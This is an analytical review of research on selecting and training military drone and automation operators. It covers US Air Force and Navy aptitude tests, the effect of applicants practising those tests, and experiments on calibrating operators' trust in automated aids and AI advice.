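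The Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM) combines the AFOQT Pilot composite, several scores from the computer test, and up to nine points for previous flying hours into one score from 1 to 99. *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)* (Trent and Aguilar, 2020) reports that applicants needed at least 25 on the Pilot composite and 10 on PCSM, unless they had a waiver. According to Joint Base San Antonio's account of pilot selection, a selection board considers the PCSM score along with grades, fitness and class rank.

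The medical screening includes a physical examination, a review of medical records, psychological tests and an interview. The psychological tests have no pass mark. A licensed psychologist uses them and the interview to judge whether the applicant has a condition that disqualifies them under Air Force rules. The screening can exclude applicants who are unwell, but it does not rank the healthy ones by how well their personalities suit the job.

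### What a minimum score of 25 would have done

*Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome* (Carretta, 2013) examined whether tests designed for manned aircraft also worked for drones. It studied 139 of the Air Force's first drone trainees without flying experience, of whom 74.8 per cent passed. The correlation with passing was 0.378 for the AFOQT Pilot composite and 0.480 for PCSM. These are good results for a selection test, although with so few trainees the true correlation for PCSM could plausibly lie between about 0.34 and 0.60.

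The drone course had no minimum PCSM score at the time. Carretta calculated that a minimum of 25 would have raised the pass rate to 80.2 per cent and kept out 12 more of the people who failed. The study's abstract does not give the number of successful trainees that this minimum would have rejected, but readers can calculate it from the other figures there.

A pass rate of 74.8 per cent means that 104 of the 139 trainees passed and 35 failed. Turning away the 12 low scorers who failed would leave 23 failing trainees. If those 23 made up 19.8 per cent of the remaining class, it would have 116 members, of whom 93 passed. The rule would therefore also have turned away 11 people who passed, which is the only whole number that fits the published pass rate.

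| PCSM score | Passed | Failed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 or higher | 93 | 23 | 116 | 80.2% |
| Below 25 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 47.8% |
| All trainees | 104 | 35 | 139 | 74.8% |

The test clearly did better than chance. If the Air Force had rejected 23 trainees at random, it would have lost about 17 who passed and avoided only six failures. But the cut-off would have turned away almost one successful pilot for every failure it prevented.

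Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the Air Force is short of. Suppose it needs 104 graduates. With the cut-off, it could start about 130 trainees instead of 139, and 26 would fail instead of 35. But it would need about 156 candidates like the ones it had been admitting to find those 130. The rule would save nine training places but require 17 more candidates, which makes sense if places are expensive and good applicants are plentiful.

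A lower cut-off score admits more people, but more of those admitted are likely to fail. Trent and Aguilar studied 6,911 trainees on manned aircraft and found that 63.2 per cent of those who scored below 10 did not complete the early stages of training. This supports the minimum score of 10 that the Air Force was using by 2020, at least for manned aircraft.

### A formula designed for other aircraft

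The Air Force uses PCSM for drone pilots, but it chose the formula's weights to predict who would complete training on manned aircraft. Trent and Aguilar also tested the formula on drone trainees, 449 in flight screening and 370 in the instrument course. The table shows how strongly several scores correlated with instructors' overall assessment of each trainee.

| Score | Flight screening | Instrument course |
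|---|---:|---:|
| PCSM | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| AFOQT Pilot composite | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Formula without joystick and pedal tests | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Previous flying hours | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| First aeroplane-tracking test (distance from target) | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Finding landmarks from a drone's heading | 0.16 | 0.17 |

For drone trainees, the formula worked as well without the joystick and pedal tests as with them. Dropping those tests could make selection fairer as well as cheaper. On the tracking test in the table, men outscored women by about one and a half standard deviations, so a woman who applies to fly drones may lose points for a skill that has little to do with her training results.

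Removing the tests would have narrowed the gap between men and women on the overall score only from 0.65 to 0.60 standard deviations, and would have slightly widened the gap between racial groups. Trent and Aguilar recommended keeping the existing formula, mainly because it was the best predictor of success on manned aircraft, which is a weaker reason to use it for drones.

Rewarding previous flying hours is also odd when the course is for people who cannot fly. In the instrument course, these hours were almost uncorrelated with trainees' daily flying grades (0.04). Applicants can also buy them. The Air Force tries to make up for this with a programme that gives selected applicants about seven and a half hours in the air, partly to help them raise their PCSM scores (De La Pena, *Rated Preparatory Program paves new paths for Airmen seeking rated career fields*). The programme may make access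 fairer, but a higher score from a few hours in a light aircraft is not good evidence that someone will be a better drone pilot.

Singapore's air force has had similar success with a shorter list of abilities. Thevaki, Yuhan and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Computerised Aptitude Selection System (Compass)*, compared the test scores of 219 drone trainees with their results at the end of the course. Success had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32 with two spatial tests and 0.25 with a multitasking test. The researchers report that the tests together explain 0.39 of the variation in results. Three tests with such modest correlations could hardly explain that much, so 0.39 is probably the combined correlation, which would mean that the tests explain about 15 per cent of the variation.

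### Does personality help?

Experts consulted by the Air Force rank traits such as conscientiousness, dependability and tolerance of stress among the most important for a drone pilot. But personality questionnaires have added little to the aptitude tests.

Carretta and King describe a study in which Chappelle and colleagues combined aptitude scores with a long personality questionnaire to predict who would complete the drone course. Adding the questionnaire raised the share of correct predictions from 57.1 to 75.2 per cent. But the questionnaire has five broad scales, each made up of six narrower ones, and the sample was small, so some scales may have matched the results by chance. Also, if about three-quarters of the trainees passed, as in Carretta's sample, guessing that everyone would pass would have been right about as often.

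Rose and colleagues (2014) tested 170 officers in flight screening and 110 in the instrument course. They found that officers who scored high on Openness, a liking for new ideas, variety and reflection, tended to do worse on several measures of training, even after the researchers allowed for PCSM. According to Carretta and King, however, none of the personality scores improved the prediction of who would complete the course, and Openness only slightly improved the prediction of a training grade.

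One explanation is that open people are less decisive, as reported in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a review for the Air Force Research Laboratory (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020). This is plausible, but rejecting curious applicants because of it would be rash. The Patriot crews who held fire in 2003 did so because they doubted what their screens showed, and a course that rewards quick, conventional decisions might give low grades to people who tend to question what they see.

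Applicants can also guess which answers an employer wants. Carretta and King cite research on air traffic controllers in which job applicants described themselves more favorably than people who took the test only for research. A questionnaire that works with trainees whose answers have no consequences for them may therefore work less well in selection.

Newer research has not solved these problems. In one of its two studies, *The FOUND questionnaire* (2025) compared 34 drone operators with 300 members of the public. The operators had an average age of 41 and volunteered through specialist online journals. Such a comparison can show how operators differ from the public, but not whether those differences made them good at the job. They may also have acquired some of the traits through the work.

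### What the job analyses found, and the Navy's test

Selection researchers usually begin with a job analysis, a systematic list of the abilities and traits that a job requires. Paullin, Ingerick and colleagues (2011) drew up such a list for the Air Force in *Identifying Best Bet Entry-Level Selection Measures* and reduced it to 21 critical characteristics for drone pilots and sensor operators. Existing tests could measure most of them, but not judgement, critical thinking, teamwork or the ability to understand and give spoken information.

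The team also developed a test in which candidates memorise letters, do sums, watch a display and listen for signals, all at the same time. The Air Force gave a modified version to applicants for several years without counting the result. Trent and Aguilar found that adding the scores to PCSM made almost no difference to how well it predicted training results.

The US Navy led a larger review a few years later. Williams, Carretta and colleagues (2014), in *Selection of UAS Personnel (SUPer) Phase I Report*, had five experts rate the importance of 115 characteristics on a five-point scale. Of the 78 that scored at least 3, existing military tests covered 57. Several of the most important gaps concerned the work of supervising a machine:

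| Characteristic | Average importance (out of 5) | What was missing |
|---|---:|---|
| Deciding which task comes first | 4.8 | Existing tests treated all tasks as equally important |
| Staying alert over long periods | 4.4 | Questionnaires covered the personality side but no test covered the mental ability |
| Problem solving | 4.2 | General mental ability tests covered it only indirectly |
| Decisiveness | 3.6 | No test of the mental ability |

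The experts removed situation awareness from their list, despite its high ratings, because it was hard to measure and usually develops through training and experience. This was reasonable for an entry test, but it means that a candidate can do very well in selection before anyone knows how well they keep track of a changing situation.

The Navy project ended in 2018 with a new test battery for Navy and Marine Corps drone operators. Mudersbach (2018), in *Optimizing personnel selection, Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, reports that researchers gave parts of it to more than 1,500 people, including drone trainees, working operators, students and recruits, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and 11 other sites. The battery takes just over an hour. A longer version might measure people more consistently, but it would take more of every applicant's time.

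The researchers found that scores on the battery were related to performance in drone training and to completing it. The Navy's announcement gives no correlations, so the battery cannot be compared with PCSM. The announcement lists memory, spatial ability, mathematics, technical knowledge and perceptual speed among the abilities assessed, but not setting priorities or staying alert, both of which the earlier review rated above 4.

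### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Researchers can see how applicants perform in training only if the Air Force admits them. The enlisted airmen whom one board selected to become drone pilots, for example, had PCSM scores from 55 to 96, with an average of 73, according to Air Mobility Command.

Studying only the people who were admitted usually makes a test look weaker than it is. For example, height would have little connection with success in a basketball team whose members were all about two metres tall, even though it matters a great deal among the general public. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how scores vary among all applicants. Trent and Aguilar's correction raised the correlation between PCSM and drone trainees' overall assessment in flight screening from 0.35 to 0.41. But the correction assumes that the relationship is the same among the people who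 were never admitted. Checking this would require admitting some low scorers, which would be expensive and would probably mean more failures.

Carretta's cut-off example has the same limitation. It shows how a minimum score of 25 would have affected 139 people whom the Air Force had already chosen. The same minimum might reject a different mix of people if it were applied to all applicants.

Another difficulty is that training differs from combat. Draheim, Sibley and colleagues (2025) recount in *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* that, during the Second World War, mental and coordination tests predicted success in early flight training well but predicted advanced training and combat skill poorly. Drone pilots may watch a house for days before they have to decide whether to strike, and a trainee's grade for flying on instruments has little obvious connection with that task.

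Personality may also seem to matter little because of the outcomes researchers choose to measure. Carretta and King cite a large study of US Army recruits, in which mental tests best predicted technical skill and personality best predicted effort and leadership. If researchers measure only whether someone passes a technical course, they are likely to conclude that mental ability is almost all that counts. Carretta and King therefore argue that researchers should take as much care in measuring job performance as in designing selection tests.

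### What happens when applicants practise

Research from 2025 showed that applicants can get copies of the selection tests online and practise them, which may change what the tests measure.

Coyne, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing*, studied 307 Navy flight students who had already taken the Navy's official selection tests. One of these was a spatial test that the Air Force also uses. Candidates see an aircraft's heading and a camera view of four car parks around a building, and must identify, for example, the southern one. The researchers gave the students this test again in a laboratory, along with several other spatial tests.

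The students' laboratory scores correlated with one another and predicted their results in training. Their official scores did not predict training results or correlate with the laboratory scores, even those from the same test. Coyne and colleagues think many applicants had learned to solve the official test without using spatial ability. For example, if an aircraft is heading towards 120 degrees and the candidate has to find the car park to the south, at 180 degrees, they can subtract to work out that it is 60 degrees clockwise from the top of the picture. Applicants can also memorise the questions, because there are only 48.

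Part of the difference may instead arise because the Navy had used the official scores to select these students, which narrows the range of those scores. The researchers deliberately did not correct for this. But selection alone seems unlikely to eliminate any relationship between two attempts at the same test. The Navy also found that the official test had gradually stopped improving its predictions of training results, as one would expect if more applicants were learning the trick.

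In September 2023, the Navy added a new spatial test that uses maps and no numbers. Within three weeks, an unofficial app had a practice version.

Joystick tests have a similar weakness. Draheim and colleagues had 146 flight students and 119 enlisted sailors take the Navy's aeroplane-tracking tests six times over two days. Scores rose sharply and were still rising at the sixth attempt, and some people changed rank. When everyone had practised equally, the correlation between scores and later flight training results stayed about the same across attempts. But in computer simulations where some applicants had practised more than others, the predictive value of the tests varied widely.

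These studies were of Navy students, so they do not show how much practice has weakened PCSM for drone pilots. The Air Force uses the same spatial test and similar tracking tests, so practice has probably affected its scores too. The correlations Carretta found in the early years of the drone course may therefore be higher than they would be for today's applicants.

### Do the tests pick good supervisors of automation?

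Most of the evidence so far concerns learning to fly. Reaper pilots use a stick and throttle for much of their work, whereas pilots of the larger Global Hawk direct a mostly automated aircraft with a keyboard and mouse. This difference matters more as armed forces recruit people for newer drones that need less hands-on control.

Brady and colleagues combined earlier studies to find which traits correlate with good performance in automation-assisted tasks, in plain monitoring, such as watching for a rare signal, and in doing several tasks at once. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Attention control is the ability to stay focused and ignore distractions.

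| Trait | Working with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | – | – |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Video game experience | 0.30 | – | – |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The high figure for spatial ability offers some support for the Air Force's approach, as long as its spatial test still measures that ability. The personality figures are much less certain because they come from few studies, many of which used very short questionnaires. Brady and colleagues warn against treating them as settled.

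The review reports a positive correlation of 0.31 between proneness to boredom and good performance with automation, but the sign seems wrong. The review's explanation, that people who are easily bored find it hard to stay vigilant, would fit a negative correlation. Perhaps some of the studies counted errors instead of correct answers. Selectors should not use the figure until someone resolves this.

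Conscientious people can be reluctant to leave work to a machine, though they might seem ideal for monitoring one. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment in which conscientious participants under heavy workload relied less on accurate automation, missed more tasks and made more mistakes. Training might correct this by teaching them when the automation is dependable.

The Patriot shootdowns give the most reason to test for complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Brady and colleagues found too few comparable studies to estimate how individual traits affect complacency. Some experiments have found that people with better attention control are less complacent. Researchers have also developed a questionnaire about whether people expect automation to be perfect. People with higher expectations tend to trust automation more, but this does not show that they will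 miss its mistakes.

Research on gaming shows why trust is hard to use as a selection measure. *Video Game Experience and Gender as Predictors of Performance and Stress* (Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 101 people supervised several simulated drones for an hour. Those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task, felt less distress, and trusted the automation more when the work was hard. That trust would help them if the automation was usually right, but it could make them slower to catch its errors.

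It is also unclear whether gaming improves the relevant skills or whether people who already have those skills enjoy games more. Brady and colleagues found that the evidence for an improvement was weak. If gaming experience mainly reflects existing abilities, testing those abilities directly would be fairer than favouring people who have played more.

Who is best suited to the job may also depend on how much of it is automated. In a US Army experiment, people directed several robots with help from a software agent. Participants with weak spatial ability did better as the agent took over more of the work, but those with strong spatial ability did worse when it took over the most. A selection test that is useful for one version of a system could therefore be less useful after an upgrade that changes the level of automation.

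Attention control is probably the most promising addition to current tests. In *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024) gave 321 young adults a version of the Navy's joystick tests, tests of attention control, and a computer task that imitated a job with several duties. The joystick tests predicted performance in the simulated job, but only because people who did well on them also had good attention control. However, the researchers designed the task not to resemble any particular job, and it did not test whether people could notice when an automated system was wrong.

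The poor results of the Air Force's multitasking test do not rule out this approach. Trent and Aguilar compared scores on the test with grades in flying courses, but a test of supervision could predict those grades poorly and still identify good supervisors.

Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025) studied work closer to the real job. They tested the attention control of 65 Navy operators of underwater drones, which search for mines, and recorded their errors during a five-day exercise. Operators with better attention control made fewer errors, such as labelling a natural object as a mine, when analysing data after a mission. The correlation between attention control and these errors was −0.34 for individuals and −0.81 for the average scores of the six platoons.

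The second figure rests on only three analysis errors in the whole exercise, so one more or one fewer could have changed it a great deal. The researchers did not know who had made each error, so they counted it against everyone in the platoon who was awake at the time. When they allowed for differences between platoons, the link with attention control was no longer statistically significant. On one of the three attention tests, operators with better scores had more planning errors.

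A stronger study would plant automation errors in a simulator, such as false tracks for a Patriot crew, and record each operator's decisions separately. Researchers could then test whether spatial ability, working memory or attention control predicts who catches the errors.

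## Experiments on training operators to trust automation correctly

Selection can favour people who tend to notice a machine's mistakes, but armed forces also have to teach this skill to the operators they already have. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two short courses for people working with an unreliable machine. One course warned people about the machine's faults. Their trust in the machine then held up better, but they did not perform measurably better than people who had received only basic training.

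### Warning a team about its pilot

The researchers recruited 60 people in and around Arizona State University and divided them into 30 teams. Each team used a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. One participant planned the route, another took the photographs, and both exchanged text messages with a third member, the pilot. A researcher in another room played the pilot, but the participants thought it was a computer program. The researcher followed a script so that the experimenters could decide when the "program" failed.

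After a slideshow and a practice mission, each team flew five 40-minute missions, the first without failures. In later missions, the automated pilot sometimes kept asking for information it had already received, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. At other times the equipment failed; for example, the photographer's screen lost its flight data.

Ten teams took each version of the training:

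| Training | What the slideshow added | What happened in the practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing beyond the basic tasks | The pilot followed the standard script |
| Coordination | Encouragement to share essential information | The pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60 |
| Calibration | A warning that the pilot made mistakes and that the team would need to persist | The pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told the team to resend the message |

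After the first and last missions, participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. The calibration teams' ratings hardly changed, and by the end these teams trusted the pilot more than either of the other groups did. This is probably because they had expected failures and so learned little from each one, whereas people who expect a competent pilot are unpleasantly surprised each time it fails.

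However, the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill, so only one question supports the finding.

The coordination teams overcame significantly more of the pilot's failures than the control teams, but the calibration teams did not. The coordination teams also photographed targets more efficiently, although they ended up trusting the pilot less than the calibration teams did. Neither course helped teams deal with equipment failures, which often required them to find another way to get missing information.

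Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer the drone. Participants who distrusted the pilot could keep working with it or give up, so judging it more accurately gave them few new options. Trust matters more when an operator has a real alternative, as a Patriot crew does when it can hold fire. The calibration course also told people to persist without giving them much practice in what to send and when. The coordination course did give that practice, which may be why its participants got past the pilot's failures.

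The experiment was also small, with ten teams in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The calibration teams' efficiency did not differ significantly from that of either of the other groups.

It is also unclear whether trust should have stayed steady, because nobody had established what rating the pilot deserved. Some loss of trust seems reasonable after several failures. A course that kept trust high through repeated failures could be dangerous if the machine were a weapon.

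### Trust ratings, reliance and correct decisions

Training can change how much people say they trust a machine, how often they follow it, or how many of their decisions are right. A course can change one of these without changing the others.

Suppose a computer labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. Three operators each say that they trust it 90 per cent, so on average their trust matches its performance perfectly. They then use it differently:

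| What the operator does | Labels accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts every label | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects ten labels at random | 90 | 82 |
| Rejects eight of the ten wrong labels and two right ones | 90 | 96 |

An operator who rejects labels at random will reject about nine correct labels for every wrong one. The operator who gets 96 right accepts the same number of labels but is better at identifying the wrong ones. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of accepted labels would distinguish the two operators.

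*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment for the US Air Force that came close to separating these results. In it, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones, and software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as enemy or friendly. The students could look at a photograph for up to two and a half seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. The labels were always right for some students, while for others one drone's labels were right only 70 per cent of the time.

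Students who received no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings, even when one was unreliable, and checked the photographs about equally often for each. Other students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every decision. These students distinguished the unreliable drone from the reliable ones in their ratings, which is the specificity that Lee and See want trust to have. But Shaw concluded that this did not lead to better performance.

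One possible reason is that knowing which drone to doubt helps only if the operator can identify its targets better than the software does, and a brief look at a photograph may not be enough for that. An armed force that teaches operators to distrust a sensor in bad weather, for example, also has to give them another way to identify what the sensor has detected.

Reliance can also change while trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants had an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent during the experiment for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ, so the ratings alone would not have shown this sensible change in behaviour.

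Information about an automated aid can change how much people rely on it, at least in some tasks, but sometimes it mainly changes their beliefs. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in it more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also cites a 2008 defence study of an aid for telling friend from foe, in which people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it more and relied on it more than people who did not.

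*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used 45 students to test three displays for a simulated robot that accompanied soldiers. Reported trust rose significantly only in the group that saw the robot's current status and the reasons for its actions, and not in the group that also saw its predictions and their uncertainty. The students' understanding of the situation did not differ significantly between displays.

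*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a 2025 experiment in which a machine estimated its own chance of error and asked a person for help when it needed it. Trust rose, over-reliance and under-reliance fell, and the team performed better. The researchers changed the machine rather than the training, and the task was classifying images. The result still makes sense, because people learned when to doubt the machine as well as how often it was wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no signal telling them when to doubt their system.

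### Warnings and the 70 per cent threshold

A general warning that a machine makes mistakes is less useful, but it may still prepare operators for the first mistake, which often follows a long run of correct advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish two errors operators can make when the automation fails. Automation bias may lead them to follow wrong advice, and complacency may keep them from noticing that they need to act when the automation gives no advice.

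A warning about one of these failures may not protect against the other. Learning to question every missile symbol does not help a crew find a missile that the computer has failed to display.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have also argued that an aid less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliable is worse than no aid at all. The figure comes largely from a 2007 review in which Wickens and Stephen Dixon fitted a line to results from 20 studies. They found that people with an aid did worse than people without one when its reliability fell below about 70 per cent.

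An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time can do harm because people follow it when they would have done better alone, especially if they are busy. An operator who can identify 80 per cent of targets unaided will drop to 65 per cent by following this aid blindly, but one who can identify only 55 per cent would gain from it. The threshold of reliability above which an aid helps must therefore vary with the operator and the task, and 70 per cent is best understood as a rough average.

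In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids helped people tell signals from background noise, but the 60 per cent aid did not. This fits a threshold between 60 and 85 per cent, although an aid can fail to help without doing harm.

A single reliability figure also does not show what kind of errors an aid makes. If five of every 100 sonar images contain a mine, a system that never reports one is 95 per cent reliable but useless. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, therefore examined both the overall reliability of a target detector in a drone simulator and its balance between missed targets and false alarms.

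The 75 per cent threshold is a reason to leave a poor aid switched off, but an aid above it is not necessarily safe. Patriot's computer was probably well above that level during the 2003 shootdowns. Training for an aid that is usually right has to concentrate on its rare mistakes.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

*Misuse of automated decision aids*, a 2008 paper by the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not as thoroughly as they should have.

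The researchers recorded what participants looked up before accepting the advice, which is better evidence of reliance than a trust rating. But more checking leads to better decisions only if the operator finds the error and knows what to do about it. Bahner and her colleagues thought that practice with failures would reduce the risk of misuse but not eliminate it.

Johnson and colleagues' calibration course cannot show whether a warning or a staged malfunction works better, because it used both. The malfunction was also mild. The pilot responded late, which is much easier to recognise as a fault than a wrong position reported without indicating any uncertainty.

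Seeing a good aid fail can also make people reluctant to use it. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people with no experience of an aid tended to trust it too much. Once they had used it, they tended to rely on it too little, even when it performed better than they did. This under-use disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own.

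Planting failures in a military exercise can make a crew trust the system too little. Suppose a system mislabels one track in 200. If an instructor mislabels five of the 20 tracks in an exercise, the crew gets useful practice but sees a failure rate of 25 per cent instead of half a per cent. The crew may then hesitate when the system correctly labels a real missile. The instructor should tell them the true rate and also run long exercises in which the system makes no mistakes. These would give the crew practice in accepting correct labels and show whether they stay alert when nothing goes wrong.

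### What people know about AI

Trainees also arrive with ideas about AI in general. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people's knowledge of AI affects their use of advice.

Participants used the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed trials in which part of the aeroplane was hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice would be right.

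Participants with a little background in AI were more likely to change their answers after AI advice than those with almost none, but those with the most background were the least likely of all. The table gives the estimated chance of switching at different levels of each measure:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
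| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If background knowledge causes the pattern, a one-hour introduction to AI could make a complete novice more likely to follow a machine's mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, and people who know more about it may differ in other ways. The sample also included few experts, as only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

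Switching measures reliance, and it includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. During practice, participants had correctly identified an average of 2.65 aeroplanes out of five, little better than tossing a coin. Someone that unsure of their own answer has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The curve therefore does not show at what level of knowledge people made the best decisions.

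Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from other people at it. The second claim is doubtful, because soldiers practise recognising aircraft and know that a mistake could kill a colleague. Their training can also raise or lower their trust in automation, as Patriot training did before and after 2003.

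Some evidence from other fields suggests that the choice of participants affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. People may not check an answer if they gain nothing from doing so.

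### The same test at West Point

Three years later, in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested their assumption by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
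| Easier trials in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easier trials in which the AI was right and they did not switch to its answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after allowing for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The participants could see enough of the aeroplane to work out the right answer, so the result reflects their decisions.

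Kahn and colleagues interpret the similar figures in the last row as equal levels of "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. The figures are probably not a good measure of it, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed is not rejecting its advice. The paper describes a comparison limited to disagreements, but the analysis includes 516 easier trials, close to the expected total with AI advice. Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so that total should be about 524.

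The cadets were about twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the public. Paying attention to test results is a good habit for an officer, but in this experiment the descriptions did not predict accuracy, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random for both kinds of adviser.

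The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They scored higher on knowledge of AI, which West Point teaches, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other differences. The cadets were also all from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022. Randomly giving some cadets an AI course before the test would show whether the course itself helps.

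The study suggests that members of the public are a poor substitute for military participants, but the cadets were not yet operators either. They spent 12 minutes on survey questions and pictures of aeroplanes, with no orders from a commander and no crew around them.

### Simulator studies of machine teammates

Two simulator studies used more realistic tasks. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military, directed drones to find survivors of an imaginary tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. They supervised four drones in some missions and eight in others. The system suggested flight paths, some of which were useful and some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could accept or reject a suggestion with or without first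 checking it on the map.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to accept suggestions without checking them, so the ratings reflected reliance, but the ratings had no meaningful relationship with mission performance. Participants checked 81 per cent of the sets of suggestions they received and usually rejected the rest. Because they checked so many, their trust had little opportunity to affect the outcome. A busier crew would have to choose what to check, so its trust would probably matter more.

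In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience used an F-16 simulator. From a tablet in the cockpit, they directed four uncrewed aircraft that helped them attack enemy air defences. The tablet combined the aircraft's sensor data into a score for each possible target, and under the rules participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. Some targets were decoys, and participants could look up the individual sensor readings to check.

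The scores were good, or good at first, in two missions and bad, or bad at first, in two others. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in the good missions and 2.4 in the bad ones. Participants rightly followed fewer recommendations in the bad missions, but this did not make up for the bad information, and they still identified fewer targets correctly.

Trust ratings during the missions did not significantly predict accuracy, although scores on a longer questionnaire afterwards correlated with it at 0.41. Scielzo and Lin conclude that higher trust led to better performance when recommendations were good. The correlation does not show this, because good recommendations would raise both trust and accuracy even if trust had no effect on decisions. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, found that teams who performed badly with a simulated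 drone trusted their artificial teammate less. This does not show that distrust hurt performance either, since the teams may have lost trust because they were doing badly.

The F-16 study has other weaknesses. CAE, a company that sells military training, funded it and helped develop the trust rating that the researchers recommend. The paper's table of missions contradicts its text about whether one of the good missions began with accurate scores. Every mission included recommendations, so nobody can tell whether the bad scores were worse than none.

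Neither simulator study compared training methods, but both are useful models for an experiment that would, because they recorded trust, reliance and performance separately. Researchers could take similar measurements in live exercises. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, measured trust among crews who used armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020.

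### Scripted advice and current AI models

The AI adviser in the West Point experiment and the pilot in Johnson and colleagues' experiment both followed scripts. In the F-16 simulator, an experimenter controlled the accuracy of the scores. Scripts let researchers test everyone fairly, but they leave out some of what makes current AI models difficult to supervise. An operator can ask a language model to justify its answer, and it may produce a convincing argument for a wrong one. An experiment that only shows operators a line of text saying that an aeroplane is hostile cannot test how they respond to such arguments.

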